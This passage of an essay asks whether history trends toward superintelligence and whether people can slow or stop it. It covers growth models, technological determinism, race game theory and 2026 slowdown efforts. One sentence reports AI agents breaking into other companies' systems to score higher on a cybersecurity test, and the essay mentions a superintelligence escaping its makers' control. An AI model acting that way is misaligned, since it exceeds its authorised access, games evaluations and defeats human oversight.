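The evidence for a direction is that areas' scores generally rose over time, often with a sudden jump after a long flat period. Most areas also had declines, some of them dramatic, and others don't show up in the plots because a neighbouring empire took over as soon as a state collapsed. Turchin and colleagues suggest that complexity works like a ratchet, since people can keep useful techniques when a state shrinks. Italians, for example, still had writing and coins after Rome fell. They also think the rise is too consistent to be aimless drift, like that of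 Gould's staggering drunkard. War between groups may have driven it, they suggest, but they had not yet tested war against other explanations.

There is some independent evidence for an attractor. People began farming separately in about a dozen regions, as *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* notes, and in many of them villages and then cities followed. In *The two types of society*, Miranda and Freeman (2020) analysed 271 societies from a version of the Seshat database and found two broad types. So societies may settle into one of two fairly stable forms, with fewer in between, rather than change gradually and steadily. But most of this research relies on the same source. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of statistical work on history, found that six of eight quantitative studies of how social complexity evolves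 used Seshat.

The Seshat scores also measure how people organise themselves, not how intelligent they or their tools are, and they stop by 1900. The claim that the same trend leads to superintelligence needs a separate argument.

### When the record is silent

About 3,700 of the roughly 21,000 data points in the 2018 study were missing. Dropping every incomplete case would have removed nearly half the cases and left a single observation for Australia and Oceania. The team instead filled each gap with plausible values, repeated this several times and checked whether the results changed. This method is sensible, but it can't recover information that was never recorded.

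A later Seshat study shows how much the handling of missing data can matter. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse, an anthropologist at Oxford, and several of the same researchers reported in *Nature* that gods who punish immoral behaviour appeared only around the time societies grew past a million people. According to LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions* (2021), 61 percent of the entries about such gods were "unknown", and the researchers had counted those entries as evidence that people did not believe in such gods.

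That mistake could produce the result by itself. A small society without writing may worship a strict god and leave no trace of it. If its descendants build a state and start writing, the god will seem to appear with the state. Bret Beheim, of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, led a reanalysis suggesting that such beliefs might be much older and have begun in much smaller groups. The original team retracted its paper in 2021 and published a corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, in 2023.

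The retraction doesn't refute the 2018 result, because that study didn't treat unknown features as absent. Still, we learn about judges, priests and officials, as well as gods, from written records, so societies with writing may look more complex partly because we know more about them. This bias should be smaller for territory and city size, which archaeologists can estimate from ruins.

### The population equation

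The most famous attempt to give history a direction in one formula came from Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist. In 1960 he and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published an equation in *Science* for the number of people in the world:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. Biologists usually assume that a growing population slows down as its members compete for food. Von Foerster reasoned that people can talk to one another and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming nature and therefore grow faster. He fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, and they deviated from the curve by only about 7 percent.

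Growth of this kind, like the fastest version of Kurzweil's law, reaches infinity on a definite date because each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. Here the date is Friday, 13 November 2026, which is also von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a population biologist interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), calls the date a joke and points out that the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

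In 1960 there were 66.87 years left, and 66.87 to the power 0.99 is about 64, so the equation gives 2.8 billion people. In 2020 there were 6.87 years left, which gives almost 27 billion.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The forecast looks accurate until about 1990, partly by luck. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and then fell by half. The equation required only 1.7 percent in 1968 but more each year afterward, reaching 14 percent by 2020. Population was slightly above the curve in 1960 and rose further above it over the next decade, and the curve did not catch up until the 1990s. This may be why one historian told Gibbs that the equation began to falter around 1993, while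 *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s.

The date passed last month with a little over eight billion people alive, but it would be unfair to treat this as a failed prophecy. Rocha, who discussed the original paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster meant it partly as a joke and partly as a warning to do something about population growth. The original paper recommended cutting families to slightly more than two children. Most of the world has since done this, largely because parents wanted smaller families.

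### Why growth sped up, and why it stopped

In 1993 the American economist Michael Kremer, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on poverty, explained why such an equation could fit the past. His simplest model works as follows:

1. Land is limited, so a given level of technology can feed only a certain number of people.
2. When technology improves, people have more surviving children until most are poor again. Population therefore rises with technology.
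3. Everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone else can copy it. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to the number of people.

Together these make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is almost exactly von Foerster's equation. Kremer compared the prediction with population estimates going back a million years.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated several groups of people for about ten thousand years. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa, which had the most people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, everyone had died out. His theory predicts this order, but there are only five cases, and the larger places also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

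The second step stopped being true. As people grew richer, they began to have fewer children instead of more, so better technology no longer led to faster population growth. Kremer knew this and built it into a fuller version of his model. His explanation is much better than the bare equation because it also shows which condition had to change for the curve to fail.

One curve probably never fit the whole past. For 10,000 BC, von Foerster's equation gives about 16 million people, while current estimates are between four and five million. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that this kind of growth fits the data only from about 1700 to 2000. A slower curve fits the earlier data and reaches infinity in the year 3130, so a statistician in 1700 with today's estimates would have placed doomsday 1,100 years later than von Foerster did.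 Yakovenko attributes the change to faster growth to industry and fossil fuels.

He also uses a formula borrowed from quantum physics to predict that population will peak at about 8.2 billion around 2030 and then fall as fast as it rose. The United Nations, which models births and deaths directly, expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The UN's method is more trustworthy because nothing about human families suggests that the decline should mirror the rise.

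### From people to output

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, found that economic output grew in steps, where von Foerster had seen a smooth curve. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) divides two million years into periods of hunting, farming and industry. World output doubled roughly every 225,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The growth rate was more or less steady within each period but rose on the order of a hundredfold from one period to the next.

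If this happened again, output would double in weeks or even days. Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change within the next century. The evidence is weak because three periods provide only two transitions, which are too few to show whether there will be a third.

David Roodman, then an economist at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, tried to allow for the accidents of history. He used estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and a model that Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, summarises informally as

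growth rate = s·yᴮ + δ + ε.

Here y is world output, s sets the overall speed, δ covers steady gains or losses such as wear and tear, and ε is a random shock such as a plague. If B is zero, the size of output doesn't affect growth. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the first term by about 46 percent.

He ran the model thousands of times from 10,000 BC, and the date when the economy became infinite varied enormously. In one run it came before 3000 BC, perhaps because of an early invention such as the wheel. In others it hadn't come by AD 5000. When he started from the real economy of 2019, the median date was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The probability that the economy would never become infinite was about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

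Roodman calls this an "impossible future" and doesn't take the number literally. The range allows for chance events and imprecise estimates, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong, and there are signs that it is. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was much higher than the model predicted from earlier data, and output since 1990 has been lower than predicted. His best-fitting curve implies growth of 8 or 9 percent a year by 2026, whereas the world economy has been growing at roughly 3 percent.

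The early data are also partly assumptions. The first figure, $1.6 billion, is four million people multiplied by $400 each, an estimate of the least a person could live on. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* who had built a model of this kind admitted that with such bad data, "fancy math" might add little to ordinary argument.

Even so, Roodman makes a good argument against expecting steady growth instead. In the standard models, growth is steady only if the economist assumes that something, usually population or technology, grows at a fixed rate. If the economy itself determines how fast everything grows, growth almost always speeds up or slows down. Most economists expect steady growth because rich countries have had it for a long time, with American output per person growing by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820. Roodman concludes that the world economy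 is less stable than it looks and could collapse if, for example, growth destroys the natural resources it needs.

### Could AI restore the feedback?

*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of his, explains why growth accelerated for so long and why it has not done so since 1880. Research gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, so an economy needs more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. As long as extra output led to more people, it also led to more inventors, and growth could speed up. Once people stopped having more children as they grew richer, the number of researchers still rose, but no longer because extra output was increasing the population.

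Falling birth rates don't have to make people poorer. Andrew Scott, an economist at London Business School, argues that ageing societies can keep growing if people stay healthy and skilled for longer, and Straus's *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms* reports new research in which lower birth rates have not reduced GDP. But evidence from local areas, such as the American commuting zones in NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), can't show what happens when there are fewer researchers worldwide, because a place like Ohio can still use ideas from California or Korea.

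AI could replace the missing researchers, since companies can buy chips much faster than people can raise and train scientists. Suppose that machines do all the work, that every $100 of machines yields $20 a year after repairs, and that the owners reinvest half. The stock of machines then grows by 10 percent a year. If research by those machines raises the yield to $40, growth rises to 20 percent. Extra output again funds more researchers, which are now machines, so growth no longer depends on the birth rate. As ideas became harder to find, each improvement would take longer, but growth would keep speeding up as long as the yield kept rising.

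This works only if machines can do nearly everything. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, and machines do the rest a hundred times faster, the whole job gets only about nine times faster. An AI system might design a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but doctors would still need months to find out whether one of them harms patients. Land and energy could also run short.

Researchers at Open Philanthropy have defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, about ten times the current rate. Growth is still far below that. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). The government had raised its earlier estimate because of consumer spending and business investment in AI. At 4.3 percent an economy doubles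 in about 16 years, and at 30 percent in less than three. One quarter is a short period to judge by, and building a data centre adds to output whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive.

Output per hour is a better measure of the feedback. In the third quarter of 2026, it was 2.1 percent higher in nonfarm businesses than a year earlier (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, November 2026). That is close to the long-run average of about 2 percent and at the low end of the range for the past two years, so AI has not yet restored the feedback on a scale that affects the whole economy. But these figures don't rule out a later acceleration, because the effect would be small while people remained the bottleneck in most work. Several years of rising productivity growth would be much better evidence than one good quarter.

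### Popper's argument

Karl Popper, the Austrian-British philosopher, thought that no amount of data could produce a predictive theory of history. He summarised his argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.
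4. There can therefore be no theory of history that predicts events as astronomers predict eclipses.

The first premise is hard to deny, and Kremer's and Roodman's models depend on it. Popper's basic argument for the second is that if we could work out today what we will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. For example, someone in the Stone Age who predicted the wheel in enough detail would have invented it.

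But this rules out only predictions of what a discovery will contain. In 1990 the scientists of the Human Genome Project planned to read the human genome by 2005. They didn't know the sequence, yet they essentially finished in 2003. Moravec similarly forecast the speed of personal computers decades ahead without knowing how engineers would build the chips. These forecasts worked because progress came from repeating or improving what people already knew how to do. By contrast, some American campaigners hoped in 1971 to cure cancer by 1976, although nobody knew what a cure would require.

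AI developers have found that performance on many tasks improves fairly regularly with computing power, so they can often estimate how capable the next system will be without knowing how it will solve a given problem. Such estimates are less reliable if superintelligence requires an idea that nobody has had. Popper's argument doesn't rule out these forecasts. He explicitly allowed predictions that certain developments would follow under certain conditions, but he objected to treating a trend as a law that holds regardless of conditions.

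His argument is much more damaging to a theory that also claims to know where superintelligence will lead. The outcome depends on what people learn about controlling such machines and what they decide to do with that knowledge. Von Foerster's curve had a similar weakness. It could hold only if new knowledge kept making the population grow faster, but people also learned how to have fewer children. American regulators approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960, a few months before his paper appeared. The pill only partly explains the decline in family size, since French families had started shrinking more than a century earlier, but nobody could have found either development by extending the curve.

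## Could people stop or redirect the path to superintelligence?

Von Foerster's curve failed because people decided to have fewer children. Those who call superintelligence inevitable usually think that no such decision could spoil their forecast, but they may be making any of three claims:

1. Someone will build superintelligence eventually.
2. It will arrive roughly when and how it now seems set to, which means within years and from a few companies racing each other.
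3. No feasible collective choice could prevent it.

The first claim is the easiest to defend. Brains show that matter can be intelligent, there is no reason to think they are as intelligent as matter can get, and people have a very long time to find something better. But this doesn't settle what will happen in the next few decades. Suppose the world banned superintelligence and the ban had a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year. It would almost certainly collapse eventually, but it would have an even chance of lasting 34 years. In that case, the first claim would be true even though the second would probably be false.

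Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the third either. Paris will almost certainly have restaurants in ten years, even though the French government could close them, as it did in March 2020. The third claim also depends on what counts as feasible. It is physically possible for every government to ban superintelligence tomorrow, but it would be hard to get them all to agree, and then to keep the agreement when cheating looked profitable.

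### Inventions that came twice

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so we would still have telephones if Bell had died as a child. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that once a culture has the necessary parts and enough able people, somebody will put the parts together.

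This is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable, but a ban would affect all inventors at once. Suppose ten teams are working independently on an invention and each has a 30 percent chance of success in the next decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent. If one team gives up, the chance is still 96 percent. But if a law cut every team's chance to 1 percent, the chance that anyone succeeded would fall to about 10 percent.

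The American economist Robert Heilbroner went further than Ogburn and Thomas in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He believed that technology advances along "one and only one grand avenue", so a society can't reach the steam mill before the hand mill, or nuclear power before electricity. He cited simultaneous inventions as evidence, and added that technology makes few sudden leaps and that scientists can often foresee its general course decades ahead. He thought the order was fixed because people need both the knowledge behind a technology and industries capable of applying it. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven toy in the first century AD, but James Watt's steam engine needed workshops that could make an iron cylinder accurately enough to fit a piston.

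The two constraints explain the order of inventions much better than where that order leads. A builder has to put up the walls before the roof, but can stop at the walls. Heilbroner himself limited the argument to societies that want to develop technology.

He also quoted a count of 21 basically different ways to fly and 20 or 30 ways to prevent pregnancy. He took it as a sign that inventions arrive in clusters, but it also suggests that people who are bound to solve a problem can still choose how. A blog post titled *technological inevitability* (2008) uses Betamax, Sony's failed video format, as a counterexample to determinism. But Betamax lost to VHS, another video format, so people still got video recorders. The example counts against the second claim and slightly in favour of the first.

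Heilbroner settled for what William James called "soft determinism". He was sure that the computer would bring technicians and bureaucrats, but he couldn't say whether they would work for a capitalist or a commissar. Much of what people want to know about superintelligence is who, if anyone, would control it.

### Societies that fall behind

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe used a theory he called military–economic adaptationism to explain why nearly all societies today take some interest in new technology. He argued that societies can arrange their technology however they like, but those that use it to become rich and well armed tend to conquer the others, outcompete them or frighten them into copying. On this view, a village or a single generation may have plenty of choice, but the world as a whole has much less over centuries.

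In the 1630s Japan's rulers expelled most Europeans and forbade Japanese people to travel abroad, and for over two centuries no foreign power punished them for it. American steam warships arrived in 1853, and within twenty years Japan had a railway and a conscript army. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* finds a similar pattern in two centuries of data from many countries. Governments adopted technology faster when power was spread among more states, which the paper attributes to leaders' fear of attack or coercion.

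Dafoe's mechanism is probably the best argument for the determinist side, because it works through ordinary fear and ambition and doesn't require history to have a purpose. But it works only if the technology strengthens whoever adopts it. Rifles and railways strengthened the countries that adopted them, but a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control would not, and the country that built it might be the first to suffer. Other countries couldn't learn from the mistake if the superintelligence destroyed them too.

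The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, argue in a 2025 essay, *The future of AI is already written*, that full automation will come whatever anyone decides. The only real choice, they say, is whether to hasten it or wait for others to bring it about. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it. Their evidence includes simultaneous inventions and the similar things built by civilisations that had no contact with each other.

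Their comparison already implies that people can affect when superintelligence arrives, and it may also imply that they can prevent it. About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and the Dutch have kept most of that land dry for centuries, though they have to keep pumping. A permanent ban on superintelligence would also need continual upkeep.

### Technologies that people held back

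People have delayed, limited or abandoned several technologies that they knew, or nearly knew, how to build. These cases are relevant to AI only if somebody stood to gain a lot by going ahead.

Human cloning fails this test. After the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, dozens of countries banned human cloning. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2017, but nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. A cloned child would take as long to grow up as any other and would give its country no advantage, so countries faced almost no competitive pressure to allow cloning.

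In the 1960s, Britain and France, the Soviet Union and the United States raced to build supersonic airliners. Congress stopped funding Boeing's version in 1971, and two years later American regulators banned civilian supersonic flights over land. Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only fourteen entered airline service, partly because of the noise but mainly because they burned so much fuel that few people could afford a ticket. Countries stopped competing because the payoff turned out to be small, and few people expect that to happen with superintelligence.

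Nuclear power is a more useful case. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, while Germany shut its last three in April 2023. The two neighbours have similar wealth and knowledge but have made opposite choices for decades. Germany could not have given up electricity, but it could close its reactors because coal, gas and wind also produce power.

Rivalry was much stronger in the case of biological weapons. The United States renounced them in 1969, and an international treaty banned them in 1972. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. But the Americans did not restart their own programme when they found out. Germs act slowly and can infect the side that releases them, and both countries had nuclear weapons anyway.

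Anthropic has suggested agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for slowing AI, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987 under which they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other inspect their bases. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating.

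This is the best of these precedents, because the two sides were bitter rivals and the weapons were useful. But both kept thousands of other nuclear warheads, so neither gave up anything decisive. Determinists can fairly say that no country has ever renounced a technology that promised both wealth and military dominance and had no good substitute.

### Closing the gates

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes "Tool AI" as a substitute for superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who also works at the Future of Life Institute, thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. He would let companies build AI that is strong in one or two of these properties, such as a highly intelligent but narrow system for designing drugs, and forbid systems that match or exceed the best humans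 in all three.

Aguirre wants governments to track the computing power used for large AI systems, cap it by law and through security features in the chips, and make developers strictly liable for the most dangerous systems. Riskier systems would also face stricter rules before anyone could train or release them. He thinks governments could enforce this because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, but that the political will is missing. He calls superhuman AI "far from inevitable", but thinks disaster is nearly inevitable if nobody interrupts the race.

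Governments could restrict AI development through the chip supply, whereas human cloning and germ weapons have no similar point of control. But a fixed cap on computing power would become less effective every year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power a language model needs for a given performance about every eight months. If that continued, a system that needed $1 billion worth of computing would need $1 million worth in under seven years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or limit research into better methods, which is much harder to police than a data centre.

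Aguirre also argues that the race has no real prize, since a superintelligence would take power from whoever built it. If governments believed this, they would have less reason to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which Aguirre co-wrote, works out how much this belief would weaken their incentive.

In their model, two states each decide whether to race or to pause. A simplified version for two equal states shows how it works. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs both states C. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, which is the figure Roussel and colleagues use, and a winner that paused has none. Suppose also that a state that races against one that pauses wins 90 percent of the time. One state's expected results are then:

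| | Other state pauses | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
| Race | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If C is below about 2, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause. If C is above about 22, each does better by pausing whatever the other does. In between, each does best by copying the other, so a joint race and a joint pause are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust.

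The result is encouraging, because a government that thought losing control of AI could kill its own people should put C far above 2. But it also has to think the catastrophe is likely enough. If it thinks racing has a 1 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, C must exceed about 43 before even a joint pause is stable. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, and cite open letters and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until someone shows it is safe and controllable. That is decent evidence about the American public, but much weaker evidence about the people who would decide in Washington or Beijing.

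When states are unequal, the leading state may be safe enough to pause while the weaker one races because it sees this as its only chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion".

### What happened in 2026

Companies and governments tried several times to slow AI in 2026, which provides some evidence about who can change its course. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow down together. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI broke into other companies' systems while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's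 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic slowed down without an incident forcing it to. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mostly to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

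Anthropic's delay of a training run probably slows the whole field very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is so small because Anthropic's researchers can keep working on everything else during the delay.

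Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic would not use it for research on making AI more capable. He suggested that the law should require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Lifland's figures for earlier milestones are similar, but both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so an error in it could affect both. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens the new proposals to slowing to 85 kilometres an hour.

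So competition doesn't dictate what a company does from month to month. A company can give up six weeks, and perhaps more. But one company can't do much to change when superintelligence arrives, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether the company has slowed down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not "ad hoc decisions".

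Amodei and Lifland disagree about the third claim. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first. He still wants democratic governments to coordinate on the pace of AI and seek what agreement they can with China. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, then make a serious attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, and the American lead is much shorter.

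Governments can also slow companies that do not want to slow down. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule closes a route by which Chinese laboratories had used Nvidia chips without importing them. Moonshot expects its major releases would take twice as long without such chips, which suggests that the rule could matter a good deal, although this estimate comes from unnamed sources and assumes a complete loss of access.

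The rule redirects the race more than it slows it, because the American leaders remain free to go as fast as they like. A longer lead would let them be more careful if they chose to. The rule also gives China more reason to make its own chips, which would make it harder to restrain later.

American legislators have so far only made proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major bills, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. That is longer than American companies' lead over Chinese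 ones, which Amodei estimates at 6 to 12 months. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but to pass a bill they will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

The year's events therefore count against the view that nobody can change anything, but they hardly test the third claim, because no major government has tried to stop superintelligence. A determinist will say this is no accident, but politicians may not have tried because they think it would be pointless.

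### Believing that nothing can be done

Suppose that C is 5 in the simplified race between two states. Each state then does best by copying the other, so it should pause if it thinks the other has at least a 38 percent chance of pausing, and race otherwise. If both governments believe that a race is inevitable, both will race, and each will take the other's racing as proof that it was right. Belief in Nick Land's view that resistance is futile could therefore help make it true, even if it started out false.

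Some American politicians do seem to have reasoned like this. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Rachel Leach analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Leach found that industry witnesses often treated AI's development as unavoidable and that senators picked up the idea. William Dally of Nvidia said that the genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush.

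The hearings show that the belief and the reluctance went together, but they can't show which caused which. Blumenthal may have judged that there weren't enough votes. An experiment could test whether the belief causes the reluctance by telling some people that superintelligence is inevitable and others that governments could prevent it, then comparing their support for a ban.

The available studies are less direct. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trust the American government to regulate AI are more likely to support regulation, perhaps because they expect it to work. But people who already favour regulation may also be more likely to trust the regulator. In *Unstoppable climate change?* (2019), a study of attitudes to climate change in many countries, Adam Mayer and Keith Smith found that fatalists were less willing to change their behaviour or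 pay to protect the environment. This fits the idea well, but it is also only a correlation.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants faced a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor has put money in a box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone and give up a guaranteed reward. The researchers compared predictions by an AI with random ones and looked at who gave up the guaranteed reward. The results suggest that faith in a predictor can make people act as if their choice were already settled. But a private decision about two boxes is very different from a vote on whether to build superintelligence.

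Believing in inevitability can also make people more active. Someone who is sure that superintelligence is coming, but not when or in what form, has good reason to work on making it safe. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* thought that no company could easily slow down alone, so they asked for a way to slow down together. The third claim is the most likely to discourage people, and it has the least evidence.

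## Does the direction of history give a reason to follow it?

Richard Sutton thinks that if superintelligence is going to arrive and take over whatever people do, we should be glad. He called AI the universe's inevitable next step, "in which case it should be embraced".

A schoolteacher who knows for certain that a tyranny will take over her country next year has good reasons to burn her letters and move her savings abroad, and perhaps even to join the ruling party to keep her children safe. But these reasons depend on what she already cares about. Her certainty gives her no reason to want the tyranny to win, or to help it. Trying to prevent the takeover would be pointless, but she could still try to delay it, since every extra month would let more people escape.

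In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morality move from how things are to how they ought to be without explaining the step. Sutton's "in which case" is a step of this kind. To make it valid, he would have to add a premise such as "whatever is inevitable is good", which is plainly false. If an asteroid were about to hit the Earth and nobody could deflect it, the impact would be inevitable but not good.

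Hume's objection is decisive against the bare inference, but a defender can answer it by supplying a better premise. People have proposed several.

### Is the process that made us good?

Wolf Tivy thinks no single power could rule the world for long. In his Palladium essay on singletons, he asks whether evolution, the process that created us, is itself good or whether our goodness is an accident. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has spent two decades warning that AI could kill everyone, thinks our goodness is an accident and that we could easily lose it. Tivy thinks evolution is good. He argues that it created everything we value, and that war and death are part of how it works. He expects whatever is valuable in us to survive and the rest to be forgotten, so he thinks we have less to fear from AI.

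Thomas Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, argued against taking evolution as a moral guide in an Oxford lecture, *Evolution and Ethics* (1893). He pointed out that evolution produced our cruelty as well as our kindness, so a murderer follows nature just as much as a philanthropist does. He also warned against hearing "fittest" as "best", since the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae if the northern hemisphere became cold enough. He concluded that moral progress depends on fighting the "cosmic process", which includes evolution, rather than imitating it.

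Huxley attacks the premise that whatever produces good things must itself be good. Tivy could reply that evolution also produced Huxley's conscience, so Huxley is using one part of nature to condemn another. Huxley more or less accepted this in a note to the lecture, granting that morality is, strictly speaking, part of the cosmic process. But the reply doesn't help Tivy. If everything people do is part of the process, so is banning superintelligence, and "follow the process" is empty advice. If the process means only natural selection, we would have to admire smallpox, which flourished for thousands of years until people wiped it out.

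It is also hard to believe that the future keeps whatever is valuable. Sophocles wrote about 120 plays, but only seven survive complete. The others may have been worse on average, but it would be strange to conclude that they were worthless. Tivy says that his claim is theological, and he suspects that no formal argument can settle it. A believer can reasonably take that position, but it gives nobody else a reason to agree.

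Tivy also doesn't think anyone is obliged to help bring about something inevitable. In Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again*, he complains that accelerationists use claims of inevitability to demoralise their opponents. If the gods have a plan that you can't affect, he writes, "maybe it's not your problem", and you might as well pursue your own ambitions.

Other writers think the direction of history gives humanity a purpose. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis, who proposes that "man evolved to mine the silicon". But a species doesn't acquire a purpose from what later happens to it. People now raise cattle for beef, but that doesn't mean wild cattle evolved for that purpose.

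### Do more capable minds deserve the future?

At a party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page is said to have called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. "Natural" and "desirable" are separate claims, and the second needs an argument. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports that Sutton has suggested one by asking why AI shouldn't be more powerful than people if it becomes smarter than they are.

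We often give power to capable people, but usually because they will use it to benefit others. A brilliant surgeon should run the operating theatre because more patients will survive, but her skill doesn't entitle her to their property. So being capable isn't enough for an AI to deserve power, and we would also need to know what it would do with that power.

Sutton and Hans Moravec add a premise about kinship by comparing AI to children. Moravec thought our biological heritage would matter much less because the machines would inherit our culture, and that libraries could preserve the biological part. Sutton asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing.

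In the interview with Patel, Sutton said it was our choice whether to regard AIs as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that if we learned the next generation would be Nazis, we wouldn't hand them power just because they were our descendants. He thought we should try to give AI good values, as parents do with children. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values. Patel doubted it, but said people can teach a child to be honest without first agreeing on all of morality.

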